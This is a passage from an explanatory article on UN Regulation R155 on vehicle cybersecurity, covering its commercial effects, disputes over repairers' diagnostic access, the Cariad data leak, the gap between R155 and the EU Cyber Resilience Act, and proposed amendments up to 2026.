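Porsche's figures are the best public evidence of a commercial cost. In 2025 its deliveries fell by 16 per cent in Germany and 13 per cent in the rest of Europe. Porsche attributed this partly to supply gaps for the petrol 718 and Macan "due to EU cybersecurity regulations". Deliveries in the two regions fell by 15,449, about half of the worldwide decline of 31,269. Most of the other half came from China, where R155 does not apply.

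R155 cannot account for all of the European loss. In its report on the first nine months of 2025, Porsche also blamed a comparison with an unusually strong 2024, when it had caught up on deliveries delayed from 2023. It has not published how much of the loss was due to each cause. Worldwide Macan deliveries still rose by 2 per cent to 84,328, and more than half of these were electric.

The 2026 figures are even weaker evidence. *Porsche 9-Month Deliveries Fall 16%* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports 178,532 deliveries from January to September, down from 212,509 a year earlier. But the EU restriction was in place throughout both periods, and by 2026 Porsche was phasing out the petrol 718 and Macan worldwide.

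British buyers could still order both models after the EU deadline. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the British industry body, told Autocar that "offloading" of non-compliant cars on Britain was "extremely improbable", although a few models near the end of production might remain on sale for a while. PistonHeads reports that both Porsches went off sale in Britain during 2025 and attributes this to cybersecurity rules. British law cannot have been the direct cause, because it did not make the rules compulsory until June 2026, and then only for new types. Porsche more likely saw little point in supplying the cars to Britain for much longer without the rest of the European market.

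### Carmakers and suppliers

Carmakers publicly complained more about the cost of updating old models than about the principle of the regulation. Volkswagen said it would be ready for the 2025 model year. Stefan Bratzel, director of Germany's Center of Automotive Management, spoke of a "cleanup in the car industry". In a study he wrote with Bratzel, cited by Kaufmann, Christian Korff of Cisco Systems said the industry could not tolerate vulnerabilities. Cisco sells security products, so it had a commercial interest in this argument.

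According to S&P Global Mobility, R155 left both carmakers and their direct suppliers unsure which skills to keep in-house. A carmaker that writes its own software may face hidden costs, such as hiring specialists and running a round-the-clock centre to monitor for attacks. It is still responsible to the approval authority for any software it buys instead. The analysts expected manufacturers to move towards more centralised electronics, which are easier to update and have security functions built into their chips, though carmakers also had reasons besides R155 to do so. This change would favour suppliers that can sell such systems.

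### Repairers and the diagnostic port

Independent repairers feared that carmakers would use security as a reason to shut them out. Garages need to read a car's fault codes and often to send it commands, for example to clear a code or recalibrate a camera after replacing a windscreen. The repairers had raised the issue while the task force was drafting R155, despite OICA's objections.

The adopted text leaves the question to other laws. Under paragraph 1.2 of the current version, R155 is "without prejudice" to national and regional legislation on access by authorised parties to a vehicle, its data and its functions. Paragraph 1.3 does the same for physical and digital replacement parts. A manufacturer therefore cannot use R155 to override a law that gives repairers access. But the clauses create no right of access themselves, so they do little to help a garage in a country without such a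 law.

The EU's main law on type approval, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, requires manufacturers to give independent operators access to diagnostic information. A recital in the EU's general safety law adds that security measures for software updates "should not compromise" this obligation.

A German test case involved both duties. Macher (2024) explains in *Der OBD-Port muss offen bleiben* that FCA Italy, now part of Stellantis, fitted its cars with "secure gateways", which control access through the on-board diagnostic (OBD) port. To get through, a mechanic had to register, log in personally to a server chosen by the carmaker, and pay for a subscription if using a generic diagnostic tool. The garage chain A.T.U. and the windscreen repairer Carglass sued. They argued that EU law did not provide for these conditions, which put them at a disadvantage to authorised repairers. According to Loyens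 & Loeff's *European Court of Justice rules on access to vehicle data*, the carmaker cited R155 and replied that the conditions were necessary for cybersecurity.

The argument had some technical merit. The diagnostic port leads to the car's internal network, and someone who can send commands through it may be able to change safety-critical software. A personal login makes anonymous misuse harder, but it also lets a carmaker set the terms on which competing repairers may work.

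On 5 October 2023, in case C-296/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) sided with the repairers, ruling that manufacturers may not attach conditions to access that Regulation 2018/858 does not contain, even on cybersecurity grounds. Morgan Lewis' *European Court of Justice Facilitates Access to Vehicle Data* (2023) notes that the access must cover writing as well as reading. AFCAR, an alliance of independent repair and parts businesses, specifies that repairers must be able to read and write while the car is stationary, but only read while it is moving. Stellantis then argued before the Cologne court, which had referred the case, that the EU judges had overlooked key points. That court also ruled against the company, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cologne Regional Court decides* (2024), an account by the repairers' lawyers.

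The judgment does not relieve a carmaker of its duty under R155 to protect the port. Morgan Lewis sees a potential tension between the judgment and this duty, and advises manufacturers to consider both early in the design of a car. The "without prejudice" clause largely resolves the legal conflict, but engineers still have to build a port that keeps out thieves without making garages ask a competitor for permission to use it.

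The ruling also covers only repair and maintenance. Autopromotec, an aftermarket trade fair, published a call for further EU legislation on other services that depend on vehicle data. In October 2024 the FIA Foundation, a road safety charity, took a "Vehicle On-Board Authorisation Concept" to the UN task force that had drafted R155. Judging by its name, the car would check who may have access, not the manufacturer's server. By September 2026 the British government had reopened the matter and was consulting on changes that could affect security-sensitive repair work, according to BVRLA's *Vehicle approval rules under review* (2026).

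## Gaps found in practice and proposed changes, July 2024 to December 2026

From July 2024, almost every new car, van, truck and bus registered in the EU had to comply with R155. An approval shows that the manufacturer satisfied an authority, but not that hackers and thieves succeed less often. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to compare thefts and security incidents in similar vehicles approved before and after the rule.

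The results would be hard to interpret. Most vehicles on the road are older than the rule, and some newer ones have old designs that qualified for the legacy clause. Manufacturers must report their monitoring results to authorities every year but need not publish them. The rule also makes companies look for attacks, so recorded incidents could rise even if vehicles became safer. The governments and industry groups that proposed amendments in 2026 mainly cited gaps in the text and difficult approvals, not incident figures.

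### The Cariad leak

On 26 November 2024 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, alerted Cariad, the Volkswagen Group's software company, to a leak of location data from about 800,000 electric cars. According to CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024), a report from the news agency DPA, the data had been accessible online for months, along with owners' contact information. heise online's *Stored in the cloud* reported that the location data for 460,000 of the cars was detailed enough to reveal how the drivers lived. Locations for VW and Seat models were accurate to within ten centimetres.

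*Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (software-defined vehicles) (Medam, 2026) traces the exposure to a memory dump (a copy of a program's working memory) that contained credentials for the cloud storage. Cariad blamed a misconfiguration in two IT applications. It fixed the problem the same day and said that no vehicles were affected, according to CyberInsider's *VW suffers major breach exposing location of 800000 electric vehicles*.

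R155 does cover such servers. Annex 5 in UNECE's consolidated text lists data breaches at back-end servers among the threats a manufacturer must consider, including unintended data sharing through administrators' errors. By November 2024 Volkswagen needed a certified CSMS to register new cars in the EU. In its 2025 annual report, the Volkswagen Group describes that system as a defence against unauthorised access to vehicles and their digital services.

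The leak shows that a certified manufacturer can still make a basic mistake and fail to notice it for months. It does not show that R155 failed, because the rule requires manufacturers to manage risks, not to prevent every breach. It is also unclear from the public accounts how Volkswagen had assessed this server, or whether such leaks were more common before the rule.

The quick repair does not prove success either. It took far less time than the Jeep's, but Cariad only had to change its own servers, not software in customers' cars. In both cases outsiders found the flaw. When a member of the European Parliament asked about the leak, Ribera (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Ribera on behalf of the European Commission*, discussed competition law and the EU's data protection rules. The data protection rules limit how much personal data a company may collect and how long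 it may keep it.

### Chargers, trackers and the Cyber Resilience Act

Cariad belonged to the same group as the carmaker, so the warning reached a company that could act on it. Many products that connect to cars come from unrelated companies. In the EU, these products may fall under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which covers the cybersecurity of products with digital elements but excludes type-approved vehicles.

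Since 11 September 2026 the CRA has required makers to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later. Most of the law's other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

Medam, of the University of Detroit Mercy, tested where the line between the two regimes falls. He collected 77 products from the target lists of the hacking contest Pwn2Own Automotive, from American and German security advisories, and from public vulnerability records. He excluded two sold only outside the EU and classified the other 75 by whether they are made exclusively for vehicles, whether another EU law fully covers their security, what form they take, and who is responsible for them.

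| Where the product falls | Main reading | Alternative reading |
|---|---|---|
| CRA side | 47 | 25 |
| Vehicle side | 11 | 11 |
| Boundary: outside both the CRA and compulsory R155 | 3 | 25 |
| Boundary: different regimes for different functions | 1 | 1 |
| Boundary: public facts insufficient | 12 | 12 |
| Neither heading | 1 | 1 |

The 47 products classed under the CRA include chargers, dashcams and trackers. Medam found that 28 of them can read data from a vehicle or act on it, although no carmaker's risk assessment covers their makers. Only one product, a service for managing charging stations, falls under neither heading.

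No law that Medam reviewed obliges the maker of such a product to tell a carmaker about a flaw. A CRA report goes to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users and whoever maintains a faulty component, but a carmaker is none of these. ENISA adds a reported flaw to the public EU database only once a fix exists and the maker agrees.

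R155 requires carmakers to monitor for vulnerabilities in their vehicle types, whatever the source, but they can find only what is public unless a contract gives them more. Carmakers will be able to report flaws to a product's maker more easily under the CRA, which will require makers to provide a contact address for vulnerability reports. This requirement applies only to units placed on the market from 11 December 2027, or substantially modified after that date.

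### The MiCODUS tracker

The MiCODUS MV720 is a GPS tracker that can cut off a car's fuel supply remotely. Researchers began trying to contact MiCODUS about the tracker's flaws in September 2021. In July 2022 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published an advisory listing five vulnerabilities. Two scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, including a master password built into the product. By September 2022 MiCODUS had reportedly fixed its web platform and apps.

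Medam asks what would happen to this information under the rules of 2026:

1. The tracker falls on the CRA side, because it is an accessory that its owner adds to the car and no type-approval rule covers it.
2. MiCODUS would have to report only if attackers were exploiting a flaw or a severe incident had occurred. The built-in password alone would not trigger a report.
3. A carmaker could read CISA's advisory. But if it keeps no record of trackers that customers install, it has nothing to match the advisory against, and the information goes no further.
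4. Suppose the carmaker then saw malicious fuel cut-offs in its own fleet data. It would have no CRA duty to report them, since the tracker is not its product. It could write to MiCODUS, which had not answered the researchers, or alert a national incident response team.

The third step depends on Medam's assumption that carmakers do not keep such records. The case also does not show that anyone exploited the flaws, or that MiCODUS sold the tracker in the EU (CISA recorded only that it was "deployed worldwide").

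A more responsive maker would not solve the problem. In February 2017 the security firm Argus told Bosch about flaws in its Drivelog Connector, a device that plugs into a car's diagnostic port. One flaw let an attacker send messages that could stop the engine. Bosch published an advisory within two months, but Medam found no public record that Bosch notified the carmakers whose vehicles were exposed.

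### How far Medam's counts can be trusted

The counts depend heavily on whether an accessory is legally a component if it could be approved as one but has not been. The CRA excludes "components" made for vehicles, and UN Regulation No. 10, on electromagnetic compatibility, allows makers to have many electronic accessories approved as components. In Medam's main reading, an unapproved dashcam is mere equipment, which the CRA covers. In the alternative reading, the dashcam is a component because it could be approved, so the CRA does not cover it. R155 would not cover it either, because R155 approval is only for whole vehicles.

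That reading moves 22 of the 75 products out of the CRA and raises the number outside both regimes from 3 to 25. The MiCODUS tracker, which Medam examined separately, would also fall outside the CRA. In July 2026 the European Commission issued non-binding guidance that also interprets the exclusion more broadly than Medam's main reading, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

Medam wrote the procedure and applied it alone, so nobody has tested whether a second person would reach the same results. He chose the search terms after a first look at the records, and could confirm EU sales for only five products. The percentages therefore describe his sample, not the market. The notification gap is better supported than the counts because it comes from the wording of the laws. How often the gap causes harm is unknown, and none of his cases reached the point where the CRA would have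 required a report.

He proposes two modest remedies. Accessory makers could publish the notices they already owe users in a machine-readable form that specifies the connection to the vehicle. Carmakers could keep records for categories of accessories, so that an advisory about a tracker would reach the right team even if the company did not know which cars had one.

### Motorcycles

Supplement 3, which is included in UNECE's consolidated text of January 2025, extended R155 to category L vehicles (two- and three-wheelers and quadricycles). According to Medam, the EU will make the rule compulsory for new types on 11 December 2027 and for existing types on 11 June 2029.

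The EU has also exempted these vehicles from the CRA, except for light two-wheelers designed to pedal. The Commission justified this on the grounds that R155 provides equivalent protection. Motorcycle manufacturers therefore avoid having to satisfy two cybersecurity laws for the same vehicle.

The timing leaves a gap because the CRA's reporting duty began in September 2026 and R155 will not bind these manufacturers until at least December 2027. In April 2026, CISA published a flaw that let an attacker force a Bluetooth connection to Zero's electric motorcycles and upload malicious firmware. CISA confirmed a fix two months later. Zero has its headquarters in the Netherlands, but neither law required it to report or repair the flaw.

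The gap for accessories is permanent under the present texts. The CRA exclusion also covers parts and equipment made only for category L vehicles, while R155 binds only the vehicle manufacturer. A tracker designed solely for motorcycles therefore falls under neither law, although on Medam's main reading the same device sold for cars would be a CRA product. The claim of equivalent protection is reasonable for the motorcycle but not for the tracker.

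Trailers have a similar problem, because EU law sets no date from which R155 is compulsory for them. Medam cites a ZF trailer controller with a published vulnerability and no patch. The truck's manufacturer might find such a vulnerability through its own monitoring, but only if that monitoring covers the trailers its trucks pull.

### Draft Supplement 4: converted vehicles

The regulation is also difficult to apply to vehicles that more than one company works on. A converter may buy an approved van and turn it into an ambulance or a motorhome, adding lights, screens and appliances. If every addition required a full cybersecurity assessment, a small converter could face most of a carmaker's obligations even for a minor addition such as a refrigerator.

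GRVA adopted a change to R155's scope in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) records that WP.29 will vote on it in March 2027 as draft Supplement 4. The May draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would exempt two kinds of equipment from further assessment:

- **Equipment with negligible cyber risk of its own**, if it connects only through an approved interface and does not interfere with the CSMS.
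- **Standard domestic, business or industrial equipment** that takes only power from the vehicle, if it is unmodified and meets the cybersecurity rules that apply to it.

The manufacturer would still have to list the exempt equipment in its application. Under the accompanying guidance, a conversion needs a new approval unless the converter has clear evidence that the original one remains valid. A conversion can become relevant to cybersecurity if it adds electronic systems, connects to an unsuitable interface or alters the protection of the wiring.

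The exemption is sensible for a refrigerator that only draws power, but it is harder to judge whether a device that exchanges data has "negligible" risk. The change also comes late for the EU, where existing types of special-purpose vehicles have had to comply since July 2026.

### Must one authority issue both documents?

In the same session GRVA adopted a more contested proposal, also for the March 2027 vote. Germany had reported a case in which one authority issued the CSMS certificate and another granted the type approval, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. Germany, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed that an authority must refuse type approval unless it issued the certificate itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), the aim was to let one authority make the whole assessment and to clarify who receives the manufacturer's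 reports.

Associations of carmakers, suppliers, and body and trailer builders opposed this. They argued that a CSMS covers a whole company and that large manufacturers often seek approvals from several authorities, each of which would have to certify the same system. GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026) summarises their objection that this would add paperwork and leave the legal consequences unclear if someone challenged one of the certificates.

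The associations wanted to let authorities accept one another's certificates by agreement. A June paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) added safeguards that would allow the approving authority to demand more information about the CSMS, refuse approval if it received too little, and receive the manufacturer's regular reports.

These safeguards would solve much of the information problem, but they would not give the approving authority control over the certificate, which only the issuing authority could withdraw. Without a common pass mark, an authority that accepts a foreign certificate also accepts another auditor's judgement. However, repeated audits could lead to conflicting verdicts on the same processes, and the proposal would not provide a common standard for resolving them.

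GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) reports that several delegations had already spoken against automatic recognition in September 2025. The task force still had no consensus on 3 September 2026, but GRVA adopted an amended version of the proposal about two weeks later, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026).

Two other changes may make audits more consistent. In March 2026, WP.29 backed requiring technical services that audit management systems to follow ISO/IEC 17021, an international standard for such auditors, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2025). In November, the working group that runs the authorities' shared database approved draft changes to its guidelines for R155, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

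### Should components have their own approval?

At present, a supplier cannot get R155 approval for a device, even one used in many vehicles. The United Kingdom proposed a separate approval for electronic components and another for installing them in vehicles that already comply with R155. The component maker would need a management system, a risk assessment and suitable protections, much as a carmaker does.

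A converter could then install an approved device without analysing its internal design again. However, a component that is secure by itself may still create a risk when connected to a particular vehicle. The British proposal originally covered a broader group of devices, but by August 2026 it was limited to components that only draw power or read data through an approved interface. The narrower proposal is easier to accept, but it excludes devices that send commands to the vehicle, where mistakes would be most dangerous.

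It is still unclear who would be responsible for the installation. On 20 November 2026 Japan's National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory asked whether the component's maker or the vehicle manufacturer would need the certificate for it. Component approval could also change which products the CRA covers. If a product falls outside the CRA merely because it could be approved, a new voluntary approval under R155 could remove more devices from the CRA without obliging their makers to seek approval.

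### When production ends or the maker closes

R155 requires a manufacturer's CSMS to cover a vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type leaves service, but the drafters never agreed how long support should last. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked GRVA what legal basis such duties have after production ends, which authority they address, and what happens to vehicle safety if the manufacturer shuts down.

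A company that still builds other models has a strong reason to keep supporting its old ones, because it needs the same certificate to keep selling. That reason disappears when the company closes. An authority could withdraw its certificate and approvals, but that would not produce any security updates. Another company could take over only if it obtained the servers, the software and the secret keys for signing updates, and R155 does not require a manufacturer to arrange this in advance.

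Requiring manufacturers to fund support or hand it over would protect owners better, but it would raise costs, especially for new manufacturers. It would probably also need insolvency law or national legislation in addition to a vehicle regulation. Germany's paper asked for guidance and did not propose a solution.

### Companies that operate automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which should enter into force in January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025.

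They allow a company other than the manufacturer to run a service with automated vehicles, and let someone end automated driving remotely. The United Kingdom pointed out that this creates a risk R155 does not clearly address. The regulation makes manufacturers manage risks from their suppliers, but a robotaxi operator is a customer. If hackers broke into the operator's control room, they might send the vehicles instructions that appeared genuine. Unlike the Jeep attack, this would not require a flaw in the vehicle, and one break-in could affect a whole fleet.

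The British proposal would add such threats to Annex 5. Manufacturers would have to identify the risks that operators pose, and tell the operators about those risks and the minimum security that workstations connected to the vehicles should have.

There is a strong case for including operators because the manufacturer designs the remote connection and knows best what a false command could do. However, the manufacturer cannot supervise every customer's staff and computers, and R155 gives it no authority to do so. It can limit which remote commands a vehicle accepts and block unsafe ones, but the operator's own security needs a rule that binds the operator.

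According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the task force decided in the summer of 2026 that the proposal needed more work. It did not discuss the proposal at its September meeting, but invited members to consider a general update of Annex 5. The rules on automated driving are therefore due to take effect before R155 explicitly covers the companies that will operate the vehicles.
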